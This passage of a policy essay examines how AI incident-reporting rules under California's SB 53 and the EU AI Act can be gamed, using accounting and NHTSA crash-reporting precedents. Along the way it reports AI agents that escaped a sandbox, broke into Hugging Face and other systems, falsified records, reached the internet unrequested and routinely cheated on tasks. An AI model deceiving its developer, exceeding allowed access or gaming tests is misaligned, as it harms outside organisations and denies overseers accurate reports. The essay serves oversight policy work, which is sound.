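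Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the definition requires a company to decide whether an event qualifies before reporting it. Often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an incident points to a greater danger, without the facts that a report would bring out. A heavy reporting burden would make this requirement easier to accept, but a California report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use.

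### The state's answer

California officials have taken the narrow view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local also reported that the law did not cover the later incidents involving Anthropic's and Meta's systems.

Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings about falsified records, so the statement is poor evidence of how the state would treat the deception element now. It is also an official's view, not a ruling. But a company that wants to read the definition narrowly can quote the office that receives the reports, much as British accounting advisers could quote the Department of Trade.

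A spokesperson for the office also defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that it is not meant to make companies report "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". This is right as a general principle. AI companies get phishing emails and have laptops stolen like any other business, and a state office would learn little about AI from reports of such incidents.

That defence is weak in this case, though, because the company's own models were the attackers. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first saw the break-in primarily as a security issue and later understood that models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning strategies their developer did not want, to solve hard tasks. A definition that depends on whether staff file an event under "security" or "model behaviour" will miss cases like this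 one even when nobody is trying to avoid a report.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The law's definition of an incident is so narrow that a lack of reports can't show whether anyone is complying.

### The same event under the EU AI Act

In Europe, OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest general-purpose models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report. The disagreement is understandable because whether the Act required a report depends on two conditions, and the incident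 does not clearly meet either.

One condition is harm, because Article 55 covers only "serious incidents", which must lead to one of the harms the Act lists. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague. The break-in caused no death or injury, and no account of it describes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. That leaves serious harm to property or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

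A company whose servers an intruder has taken over has suffered some harm to its property, though whether that harm is "serious" is arguable. If the agents had taken personal data, OpenAI could also have had a rights breach to report, but in July KQED wrote that it was still unclear whether they had taken any customer or partner data. The European trigger therefore still requires harm, but it reaches further than California's harm categories because a company can owe a report without physical injury or catastrophic damage.

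The other condition concerns the model, and it could make one incident reportable when a nearly identical one is not. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A separate provision excludes research, testing and development on models before release. On a straightforward reading, Article 55 therefore does not cover an incident that involves only an unreleased research model.

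METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on the European market at the time, then a covered model took part in the attack, and OpenAI had a duty to report it to the AI Office. Without Sol, the research model might have carried out almost the same attack on the same victim without OpenAI having any clear duty to report it under Article 55.

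Two arguments support a wider reading. Article 55 places the duty on the provider and refers to serious incidents in general, without requiring that a released model caused them, and OpenAI is a provider because of its other models. The Commission could also say that breaking into another company is not research or testing, whatever the agents were supposed to be doing. Both arguments are reasonable, but the definition of "general-purpose AI model" would support a company that wanted to stay silent.

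Arnold and Llerena expect the models that developers use internally to usually be more capable than those they sell, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards, especially in tests of dangerous abilities. The July attack took place under those conditions. An authority that learns only about released models will tend to learn about a new danger months after the developer first faces it.

In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission's conclusions could settle the scope of Article 55. Drafters elsewhere who plan to copy the European wording should wait for those conclusions or, better, state expressly that unreleased models count.

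### How a test exception can swallow the rule

Exempting some tests from reporting makes sense. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to see whether a model is capable of it, and a company that had to file a report every time this worked would either run fewer tests or overwhelm the authority with reports of behaviour the company had set out to produce.

An exception for tests is difficult to write because a model may do more than the test asked. KQED gives an example from April 2026, when a researcher asked an early Mythos model, made by Anthropic, to escape from an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then built a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not requested. An exception that covers "the evaluation" as a whole would cover both the escape and the unrequested internet access.

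A company could exploit California's exception by beginning every test plan with a standard paragraph saying that the run's purposes include observing whether the model will deceive its developer, and then letting its engineers write code with the model as usual. This could work better than simply relabelling its internal runs. The paragraph takes almost no effort to write and covers every future run. A court might ask what, besides the paragraph, the company had designed to bring out the deception, but only if someone outside the company learned of the event.

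The label that helps a developer avoid reporting differs between jurisdictions. In California a developer gains nothing by calling a run "internal use", because the law covers internal use and requires the state's reporting form to include a question about it. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release. These summaries fill only part of the gap, because they describe assessments rather than events, and a developer can replace the default three-month schedule with another reasonable schedule it chooses.

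In Europe, a developer could try to avoid reporting by labelling a model "research". It could keep its strongest model off the market indefinitely, use it every day to write software or produce training data for the models it sells, and still call it a prototype. Some of that use would be ordinary research, but some would look much more like using a finished product. The Act's text sets no number of users or months after which a model stops being a prototype.

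The incident exposes gaps in two definitions, but it is not an example of gaming. The hacking test was a real test, and there is no evidence that OpenAI chose that label to avoid a report. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, but OpenAI volunteered that its own models were behind it. OpenAI also told the European authorities, gave METR access to more than a thousand transcripts and notified other organisations that its models had affected.

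KQED observed in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that this did not mean other companies had had none. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes companies deciding for themselves how, when and what to report after such events. When companies have that much discretion, the one that discloses the most can easily look the most dangerous.

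A narrower exception would keep most of the benefit of exempting tests. It could apply only if the developer wrote down beforehand the specific behaviour it was trying to produce, and it could end as soon as the model did something else or affected anything outside the test environment. Only the requested part of the Mythos test would then stay exempt. The July attack would lose any exemption when the agents left the sandbox, even if OpenAI had called the whole exercise a deception test.

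### How many reports a wider trigger would bring

The strongest official case against near-miss reporting is in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), where the American road safety agency replies to public comments on crash reporting for automated and assisted driving. The agency declined to add near misses, or cases where an automated system intervened successfully without a collision, because reporting them "would increase the reporting burden". It had recently redesigned the rule to focus on the kinds of report that had most often helped its investigations. After reading thousands of reports since 2021, it had also concluded that minor "fender benders" were less likely to yield information it could act on.

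Reporting crashes already takes considerable time. NHTSA expects 9,574 submissions a year from about 110 companies, at roughly two hours each, or 19,208 hours in total. About 9,100 of the submissions are first reports of a crash, and the rest are updates. No one knows how many near misses there are for each crash, but if there were ten, and each took two hours to report, companies would spend about 183,000 more hours a year on reporting, and NHTSA would have more than 90,000 extra reports to read.

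NHTSA's definition of a crash also leaves less to a company's judgment. It requires physical impact with a road user or property, and at least an allegation of damage, injury or death. The agency says it wanted a broad and objective definition for this reason. Near misses are harder to define objectively. When a car brakes hard, the company has to decide whether it nearly hit a cyclist or mistook a shadow for one. A company that makes this decision thousands of times a year can, without lying, lean towards the answer that avoids a report.

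These reasons hold for cars but apply only partly to frontier models. Crashes are common enough that NHTSA can find a defect from reports of actual harm, and it can check those reports against police records, news stories and drivers' complaints. Serious incidents at AI developers are rarer and much less visible from outside. The worst harm that the laws are meant to prevent has not happened yet, and an authority that waits for enough of it to find a pattern will act too late.

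The number of reports would also be different. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) summarises OpenAI's wider review of what its models had done online during training and testing. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties and was still looking for more cases. The cases it had found ranged from getting round access controls to "agent spam", in which agents post material on other people's sites that may need cleaning up. A small state office could manage dozens of reports covering months of activity at one of the largest developers.

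A badly written trigger could still produce too many reports. If the rule covered every attempt by a model to cheat, the July test alone might have generated more than a thousand, one for each agent on the message board. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR finding that models "routinely" tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. The rule should therefore count a connected series of acts as one incident, and should probably exclude cheating that stays inside the test.

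Arnold and Llerena think the law can cover a wider range of events where reports are as short as California's, and would keep narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and submit many reports periodically instead of during an emergency. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

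Neither proposal removes the problem of vague words, so NHTSA's approach to crashes is worth borrowing. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a physical impact is a model entering a computer system without the owner's permission. A draft trigger could read: "A developer must report when one of its models gains access to another organisation's system without that organisation's permission, whatever the purpose of the run." This trigger doesn't require a finding about deception, control or catastrophic risk. The developer couldn't avoid reporting by relabelling the run as an evaluation or keeping the model off the market, and it couldn't supply the missing permission itself, because only the system's owner can give that.

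The draft would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. It would probably also have covered an intrusion on 18 June into an Australian government portal for health-spending statistics. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister attributed the intrusion to an OpenAI agent in September. The draft would not have covered agents that only read public pages on US government websites, activity that OpenAI also disclosed that month. That exclusion seems right, since anyone may read those pages.

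Under the draft, an intrusion could still go unreported, because a developer that keeps poor records of what its agents do online may never notice it and the victim may not know whom to blame. The draft would also miss the unexpected messages between agents in May, because they stayed inside OpenAI. Covering those messages requires a second trigger for failed safeguards, which could apply when agents get round a barrier that the developer had set up to isolate them. A developer could avoid this trigger by not setting up the barrier, so it works only alongside a rule that requires isolation for dangerous tests.

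## Setting severity thresholds

After choosing a trigger, a drafter has to decide how bad an event must be before a company reports it. A numerical threshold looks like the safest choice, but it still leaves room for argument because under most reporting rules the company itself works out the number for each event.

Suppose a rule requires a report whenever an AI system causes losses of more than $1 million. A company's purchasing agent places wrong orders for three customers, who lose about $1.2 million between them. The company could underestimate the harm by counting only the refunds, not the customers' lost sales. It could split the event into three failures of $400,000 each. Or, before anything went wrong, it could have replaced one agent that could spend $1.9 million with two that could spend $950,000 each, which is below the threshold. Accountants have used all three moves for decades,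 and the moves are much easier to study in accounting records than in AI incidents.

### A lease at 89.9%

From 1976, an American company that leased a machine or a building had to decide whether the lease was really a purchase on credit. If it was, the company put the asset and the debt on its balance sheet. If it was an ordinary rental, the company disclosed the future payments only in the notes to its accounts.

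A lease counted as a purchase if it met any one of four tests: the company would own the asset at the end, the company could buy the asset cheaply, the lease ran for at least 75% of the asset's useful life, or the present value of the payments (what future payments are worth today) was at least 90% of the asset's value.

Suppose a company leases a machine worth $10 million, and the lease meets none of the other tests. If the payments are worth $9 million today, the company reports a debt of $9 million, but if they are worth $10,000 less, or 89.9% of the machine's value, it reports no debt for the lease.

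Staff at the SEC (2005), the US securities regulator, reported that leases clustered just short of these thresholds. Lawyers, banks, insurers and accountants helped to write the leases, and the staff called lease structuring "an industry unto itself". Robert Herz, who chaired the American accounting standard setter, told CFO magazine that the rules let companies keep all leases off the balance sheet. Variable payments and optional extensions made this easier, because they could change the result of a test while barely changing what the company expected to pay.

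SEC staff estimated from a sample of 200 companies that American listed companies owed about $1.25 trillion in future payments on leases they kept off their balance sheets, compared with about $45 billion on leases they recorded as purchases. These totals don't measure gaming, since many of the leases were genuine rentals. The staff didn't publish a count of leases at each percentage, so the evidence of clustering is mainly their experience of reviewing company accounts. That experience is good evidence that the practice was common, but it doesn't show what any particular company did.

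The staff added that the lease test would have a much better reputation if companies still signed the kinds of leases that existed when the standard setters debated it. Anyone who sets an incident threshold by studying past incidents has the same problem, because those incidents happened before anyone had a reason to keep them below the threshold.

In 2016 the American and international standard setters replaced their lease accounting standards with ASC 842 and IFRS 16, which most large companies had to apply from 2019. Companies that lease assets now put nearly every lease longer than 12 months on their balance sheets. They can still avoid this by writing leases of 12 months or less, but doing so usually keeps no more than a year's rent off the balance sheet. An incident threshold is similarly harder to game if it is set low enough that an event just below it is too small to be worth disguising.

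### Enron's 3%

Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, used separate legal entities to keep debts out of its accounts. Under the guidance of the time, a company generally had to include such an entity in its accounts if the company had voting control. It could usually leave the entity out if an independent investor had voting control and had put in money worth at least 3% of the entity's assets. An outsider's $3 million could therefore keep a $100 million entity out of the company's accounts, even if the entity's founding documents fixed nearly everything it would do, for the company's benefit. The orphan subsidiaries that McBarnet and Whelan studied in Britain worked in much the same way.

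Enron's bankruptcy examiner, whose findings the SEC staff summarised, concluded that techniques of this kind let it report $10.2 billion of debt for 2000 instead of $22.1 billion. The 3% test accounts for only part of the difference. Enron also split loans into pieces, in what it called "prepay" deals:

1. A bank paid an intermediary for future deliveries of a commodity such as oil or gas.
2. The intermediary paid Enron for future deliveries of the same commodity.
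3. Enron promised to buy the commodity from the bank later, for more than it had received.

Each contract looked like an ordinary commodity trade, but together the deliveries cancelled out. Enron received cash up front and owed a larger sum later, which is a loan. The SEC staff said Enron should have recorded it as one, so this was improper accounting rather than lawful use of a gap in the rules.

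Incident definitions that set a numerical threshold per incident have what accountants call a "unit of account" problem. In accounting, the same facts can look different depending on how many contracts one treats as a single transaction. Likewise, whether harm meets a reporting threshold can depend on how many events one treats as a single incident.

### Lehman's 105%

*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), the court-ordered investigation of Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, explains how the investment bank used a percentage and a reporting date together.

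Banks often raise cash through a "repo", handing over securities and agreeing to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a secured loan, and the accounting standard treated it as one if the borrower kept effective control of the securities. The borrower kept control if it held enough cash from the deal to cover "substantially all" of the cost of replacing them. According to the standard's explanatory text, deals in which the securities were worth around 98% to 102% of the cash typically met this condition, and other arrangements typically fell well outside it.

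Lehman therefore handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, in deals it called Repo 105. For shares, it handed over at least $108. Since $100 would not buy back $105 of bonds, Lehman argued that it had given up control and could record a sale. The lenders had not usually asked for the extra securities. Lehman also needed a lawyer's opinion that the deal was legally a sale. It couldn't get one under American law, so it ran the deals through its London company under English law.

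Lehman shrank its balance sheet by using the cash it received for the bonds to pay off other debts. Recording a sale only replaced the bonds with cash. For example, a bank with $400 billion of assets and $25 billion of its own capital has assets of 16 times its capital. If it hands over $52.5 billion of bonds for $50 billion of cash, records the $2.5 billion difference as an asset, and pays off $50 billion of debt, it reports assets of $350 billion, or 14 times its capital. About a week later it borrows $50 billion, buys back the bonds and returns to 16 times.

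The real figures for Lehman's last three published quarters were similar. Net leverage is the same ratio with some assets left out.

| Quarter-end | Removed through Repo 105 and 108 | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without the deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.38 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

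Papers prepared by Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, treated anything that moved the ratio by 0.1 as material.

These deals cost more than ordinary repos, and Valukas found no business purpose for them beyond improving the reported figures. Near the end of one quarter, a manager who wanted another $2 billion removed from the balance sheet wrote, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." The deals worked because investors saw the balance sheet as it stood on the last day of the quarter, so Lehman needed most of them for only seven to ten days. If Lehman had reported a daily average, it would have had to keep tens of billions of dollars off its books all quarter to get the same effect.

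Lehman did not follow its internal guideline that month-end use should not exceed 120% of the daily average. Valukas thought such limits were probably meant to keep the deals from attracting notice.

The emails prove that Lehman shaped deals to improve its accounts, which is more than the SEC staff could show about individual leases. Valukas left open whether the deals technically complied with the accounting standard, but he did find enough evidence for a court to conclude that Lehman's failure to disclose them had made its accounts materially misleading.

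Lehman's staff believed that by late 2007 no rival still used this device, though Valukas did not check. But banks have other ways to shrink their balance sheets for a reporting date. When regulators brought in a new leverage ratio after the crisis, many European banks calculated it from quarter-end figures, while large American banks averaged their assets over the quarter. Repo activity then fell sharply at quarter-ends, mainly among the banks that used quarter-end figures. Both groups traded in the same markets, which is good evidence that the calculation method caused the difference. In 2019 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, added a requirement that large banks disclose a ratio based on daily averages of their repos and similar deals.

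### California's fifty people and billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, sets catastrophic-risk thresholds so high that few companies will ever need to aim just below them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths falls outside the definition, and so does a risk of exactly 50. New York's whistleblower law, the institute notes, covers significant harm to even one person.

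An earlier version of the bill set the casualty figure at more than 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The property figure was already $1 billion. The legislature could presumably have chosen 25 or 75 people just as easily.

The definition counts only harm from a "single incident", and that phrase is easier to exploit than either number. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and, over three months, steals $30 million from each of 40 companies, for a total of $1.2 billion. Nobody is hurt, so the escape does not count under the law's loss-of-control category. If the thefts count as a single incident, the developer has to report harm from a catastrophic risk. If they count as 40 incidents, each reaches only 3% of the threshold, and the developer has to report only if the agent's behaviour meets the separate test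 for deception.

The law doesn't define "single incident". The state could argue that the thefts were one incident because one model carried them all out with the same aim. The developer could answer that they were separate because the victims, dates and methods were all different. It could also prepare for this dispute by opening a separate file for each victim and never writing a memo that connects them. The Institute for Law & AI raises the same problem with deaths, noting that a model could endanger the lives of hundreds of people through separate channels and at different times without creating a reportable risk.

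Low estimates are also a problem, because the law gives no method for valuing damage. It defines property to include "intangible property", so stolen data may count, but a customer list has no obvious price. A fall in share prices never counts, an exemption that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among the changes made to address opposition. The exemption is reasonable, since share prices fall for many reasons, including rumours. But when a company loses customers after an attack, the developer's critics and defenders could argue for years over how much of the loss is damage to property.

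The incident definition most naturally means that harm must reach these figures before a company has to report it, but it can be read another way. The figures describe the size of a *risk*, while the incident category covers "harm resulting from the materialization" of that risk. If an attack could foreseeably have killed 300 people but killed ten, the state could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialized and that the ten deaths were the resulting harm. The instruction to construe the law liberally would help, but a drafter shouldn't rely on it. Adding "whether or not the harm reached that size" to the definition would settle the question.

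The California Legislature also wrote a lower threshold in the same act but did not apply it to company reports. In the whistleblower chapter, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death, injury or any damage to property. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects. The legislature could extend the reporting duty to property damage by using the same wording in the rules for company reports.

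### A thousand dollars and a tow truck

NHTSA mostly uses severity criteria that a company doesn't have to estimate, such as whether someone was taken to hospital or an air bag deployed. The injured person doesn't have to be in the automated car, and the air bag can be in any vehicle in the crash.

In 2025 the agency added a dollar threshold for less serious crashes of automated driving systems. The maker must include a crash in its monthly reports if the property damage is "reasonably expected to exceed $1,000". This speeds up reporting because the maker doesn't have to wait for a repair bill, but the maker has to guess the cost of the damage.

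Suppose another car bumps into a stationary robotaxi and damages a sensor. An outside garage would charge $1,400 to replace and recalibrate it, but the operator's own workshop could do it for $700 in parts and wages. The operator could honestly use either figure, and would naturally prefer the one that avoids having to file a report. If the operator expects the cost to be between $400 and $1,800, it is also unclear whether "reasonably expected" refers to the most likely cost, the average or the worst case.

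This guess has a limited effect because NHTSA requires a report even below $1,000 if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. A low estimate therefore helps a company avoid reporting mainly when another vehicle hit the automated car. The agency wanted this exception to filter out many cases in which the car was standing still, though it acknowledges that automated technology can contribute to such crashes. If a car often brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind at low speed, the exception would remove those crashes from the reports, even though the pattern would be more informative than any one crash.

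The 2025 order also dropped the tow-away criterion for Level 2 systems but kept it for automated driving systems. NHTSA justifies the difference on the grounds that automated driving systems have more control over the car. That supports overseeing them more closely, but a tow-away is still evidence that a Level 2 crash was serious. The difference also gives makers another reason to prefer the Level 2 label.

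NHTSA openly removed towing as a reporting criterion for Level 2 crashes in June 2025, so a maker that leaves out a crash that met only that criterion isn't gaming the rule. Reports from after the change should still show fewer Level 2 crashes than earlier ones, even if makers change nothing and the roads are no safer.

### Facts that someone else creates

The simplest defence against low estimates is to replace the estimate with an observable event, such as a person being taken to hospital or an air bag firing. The paramedic who decides whether to take someone to hospital has no stake in the reporting rule, and a sensor fires the air bag within milliseconds regardless of the rule.

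Such proxies are imperfect. Someone with a concussion may go home and see a doctor two days later. A robotaxi company could send a nurse to the scene, which might be good care but would also reduce trips to hospital. Carmakers design the sensors that fire their air bags, although making an air bag less sensitive to avoid reporting crashes would be dangerous and expensive. A drafter can cover some of the cases that one proxy misses by listing several and requiring a report when any one of them is met, as NHTSA does.

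For frontier AI, suitable proxies could include:

- a hospital that diverts ambulances because its computers are down
- an organisation that shuts off a service for more than an hour
- a victim that has to notify its own customers of a data breach
- a bank or insurer that pays a claim for the loss.

These facts come from people outside the developer, who usually keep a record of them. But the developer may not hear about them, so a rule should require it to ask the organisations it knows its model has affected.

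Some harms still need a dollar threshold. For these, the rule should state what to count, preferably the full loss before insurance payments or refunds, and require a report if the top of a reasonable range of estimates exceeds the threshold. In the robotaxi case, a range of $400 to $1,800 would require a report. The company could avoid reporting only by getting better evidence that the cost was lower, which gives it a reason to investigate rather than guess low.

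### Adding connected events together

To stop splitting, a drafter has to say when several events count as one. A clause could read, "When deciding whether harm passes a threshold, a developer must add together all events in any 12-month period that involve the same model or copies of it and share a cause, a method or an objective." The 40 thefts would then count as $1.2 billion of harm, even if the agent used a different trick on each company, because they shared an objective.

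"Any 12-month period" is safer than "a calendar year", which would put $600 million of theft in December and $600 million in January in different years. The rule should also combine events that share a cause, a method or an objective. If events had to share all three, a developer could separate them by finding one difference.

Under the clause, a company could end up adding unrelated accidents together, because almost any two failures of the same model share a cause at some level, such as its training. A drafter can limit this by requiring a specific shared cause, such as the same security flaw, though a company will then argue about what counts as specific. The SEC staff expected the equivalent question in accounting to remain a challenge for standard setters, auditors and regulators, and there is no reason to think it will be easier for AI.

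Combining events into one incident can also help a developer hide some of them. After reporting one theft, a developer might treat the next 39 as part of the same incident and send nothing more. The rule should combine events to decide whether they are serious enough to report, but still require the developer to list each one and update the list when new victims appear.

### Averages, totals and peaks

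Averaging works for banks because leverage is a continuing condition, so a few days of reduced leverage at the end of a quarter barely change a daily average. Averaging would be a mistake for most AI incidents, which are sudden. If an AI failure shuts down an emergency phone line for two hours, the line's availability over a 30-day month is still above 99.7%.

For a sudden event, the rule should base the threshold on peak or total severity. Suppose a developer must report when its agents have control of more than 100 outside computers "at the time of assessment". The agents seize 500, and the developer regains control of 450 before it counts. It was right to act quickly, but because only 50 remain, it doesn't have to report the incident. Changing the wording to "at any time" would remove the advantage of counting late without discouraging the clean-up.

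Averages are still useful for thresholds about ordinary operation, such as the share of a model's answers that contain dangerous instructions. If a developer measures this once a quarter, it can tighten its filters just for the week of the test. Daily measurements make that harder, and a large gap between the reporting day's figure and the average would be worth investigating. Lehman's unused 120% guideline would have been a decent warning signal if someone outside the bank had checked it.

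### Tiers instead of one cliff

With a single threshold, a company must send a full report for an incident just above the line but nothing for one just below it. This gives the company a strong reason to keep incidents below the line, and the authority cannot question a classification it never sees. Even when tiers only partly remove this incentive, they let the authority see the classifications.

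NHTSA already uses two tiers for automated driving systems, with five-day reports for the most serious crashes and monthly reports for many others. An operator that wrongly puts a crash in the monthly tier still has to describe it, so the agency can notice that someone went to hospital. A similar scheme for frontier models could start from the trigger of unauthorised access to another organisation's system:

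| What happened | What the developer sends |
|---|---|
| A model entered the system, with no known harm | An entry in a monthly list |
| The owner lost data or money, or shut down a service | A short report |
| Someone died or went to hospital, an emergency service stopped working, or connected losses passed $1 million | A full report with supporting records |

The $1 million figure is only an example. Its exact level matters less than it would in a rule with one threshold, because a developer that estimates $950,000 still has to send the short report and explain its estimate.

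Companies will still try to keep incidents in a lower tier if the next one requires much more work, so tiers work best when the work increases gradually. Each added threshold also creates another place for reports to cluster just below it, which statistical tests may detect. The lowest tier needs to have almost no severity requirement, or companies will have the same incentive to keep incidents below the reporting threshold, only at a lower severity.

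### Would low thresholds bury the agency?

A low threshold can waste an agency's time, and an official who receives thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one. A company could exploit this by hiding a serious report among many minor ones.

NHTSA's experience suggests that the number of reports is manageable when the forms are simple. The agency expects about 38 submissions per working day, and preparing them takes the industry the equivalent of roughly ten full-time employees. The lower tier of automated-driving reports accounts for 2,615 submissions and 5,226 hours, a little over a quarter of the work.

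NHTSA's estimate of the industry's reporting work fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208, partly because the agency narrowed what companies must report. NHTSA also stopped requiring multiple reports of the same crash when companies had nothing different to add, scheduled updates with no new information, and monthly filings from companies with no crashes. Eliminating some categories of paperwork accounted for 5,639 of the 12,111 hours saved. An agency that feels it receives too many reports should look for duplicate and empty ones before it raises the severity threshold.

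The objection is weak for frontier developers, whose serious incidents are much rarer than crashes, but stronger for products with very many users. If a chatbot has 500 million users and one in a million has a harmful conversation each month, that one product produces 500 cases a month. Reporting each one individually would help nobody. The company could send monthly totals by type of harm, report deaths and hospital treatment separately, and keep the underlying records so the authority can ask for a sample.

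## Setting the time window around a failure

A crash can meet every severity threshold and still go unreported because the AI system was off when it happened. Rules address this by setting a time window around the harm. The best-known worry about these windows is that a car's driving software might switch itself off just before an impact so that the maker can truthfully say a human was driving.

### Less than a second before impact

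The worry comes from one sentence in NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), which reports that Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, gave up control on average less than one second before the first impact in the 16 crashes the agency had analysed by June 2022. NHTSA opened the investigation in August 2021 because Tesla cars using Autopilot had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier crash. The 16 crashes involved emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, and they injured 15 people and killed one.

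A rule that counts only systems still running at the moment of impact would miss a crash like that. If the mean gap across 16 crashes was under one second, the gaps add up to less than 16 seconds, so at most three of them can have lasted five seconds or more. A five-second window would therefore have covered at least 13 of the crashes, and a 30-second window would have covered all of them.

NHTSA did not explain why Autopilot disengaged, and there are innocent explanations. A driver who brakes or grabs the wheel at the last moment switches the system off. The software may also disengage when it detects something it cannot handle. Collision warnings sounded just before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half, which fits late detection of the obstacle.

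Tesla also had little to gain under the reporting rules. Twelve of the 16 crashes happened before the Standing General Order existed, and the order has had a 30-second window from the start. To show that Tesla timed the switch-off to escape blame, an investigator would need evidence such as code that ends control for no engineering reason or messages about how the company wanted crashes to be recorded, and NHTSA published neither.

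The finding does weaken the common defence that Autopilot was off at impact, because that can be true of a crash in which Autopilot was steering two seconds earlier. Futurism was right that the finding called into question crash reports that had seemed to clear Autopilot.

The drivers also had little chance to take over. Where NHTSA had video, it found that the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, every driver had hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. A driver who has not reacted by then can do little in the last second.

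### What counts as "engaged"

Under the Standing General Order, a crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The window runs to the end of the crash because a car can hit a second object after the first, and its software may still be steering in between.

NHTSA later had to define "engaged" and did so in its second amendment, according to Walters and Watkins (2023) in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. NHTSA kept the definition in the current order. The definition includes attempts to give the system full or partial control during the 30-second window, even if the system rejected the attempt, aborted it or was still taking over.

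Suppose a driver presses the button to turn on the driving system, lets go of the wheel and misses the tone that means the system hasn't turned on. Nobody steers for the next four seconds, and the car crashes. The car's log shows that the system was never on, so without this definition the maker could say it had nothing to report, even though a confusing design may have caused the crash.

A system can also be only partly on at impact. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), released when the agency closed its Tesla investigation, describes 55 crashes in which the driver had apparently switched off Autopilot's steering by turning the wheel, perhaps without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. A car that controls only its speed is at Level 1, which the order does not cover. If only the moment of impact counted, Tesla could have left all 55 crashes out of its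 reports.

In 43 of these 55 cases, the crash came less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. A five-second window would miss up to 12 of them, or 22%. Missing them would matter, because an agency looking for design defects wants to know when drivers wrongly believe the car is steering.

Some other carmakers' systems suspend steering help when the driver turns the wheel, then resume it automatically. A company could call such a system "suspended" instead of "engaged". With a 30-second window, the label rarely matters because the system will usually have been fully on at some point during that time.

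Accounts of a fatal crash in Texas show how differently people can use the word "engaged". On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said it was not engaged at the time (Transport Topics, 2026).

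The National Transportation Safety Board gave a fuller account in its preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The federal investigators wrote that the driver "had engaged" the software at the time of the crash, but had overridden it beforehand by pressing the accelerator to 100%. These facts partly support both the driver's account and Tesla's.

Under the Standing General Order, Tesla has to report the crash if the software was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so the argument doesn't need to be settled first. The investigators give no time for the override, but at 70 mph a car covers nearly 0.6 miles in 30 seconds, which is a long way on a residential street, so the override probably fell inside the window. Tesla could report the crash without accepting that the software caused it.

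### One crash under three windows

In an invented case, a Level 2 car is travelling at 65 mph at night, and a fire engine has stopped in its lane.

- 12 seconds before impact, the fire engine comes into view.
- 7 seconds before, the software fails to make sense of the flashing lights, sounds a chime and hands control to the driver.
- 3 seconds before, the driver looks up from a phone.
- 1 second before, the driver brakes.
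- The car hits the fire engine and an air bag deploys.

The crash is serious enough to report because the air bag deployed, so whether the maker must report it depends only on the time window. The software disengaged seven seconds before impact, leaving the driver in control. The maker must therefore report the crash under a 30-second window, but not under a window of zero or five seconds.

The table changes what happened before the impact and leaves everything else the same. The last column uses NHTSA's definition of "engaged".

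| Before the impact | 0 seconds | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software stays on throughout | Report | Report | Report |
| Software stops 0.8 seconds before | No report | Report | Report |
| Software hands over 7 seconds before | No report | No report | Report |
| Driver tries to switch it on 4 seconds before, and it refuses | No report | Only if attempts count | Report |
| Driver takes over 25 seconds before, then makes an unrelated mistake | No report | No report | Report |
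| Driver takes over 40 seconds before | No report | No report | No report |

The drawback of a wide window is that the maker must report some crashes the software had nothing to do with, such as one where the driver took control 25 seconds beforehand.

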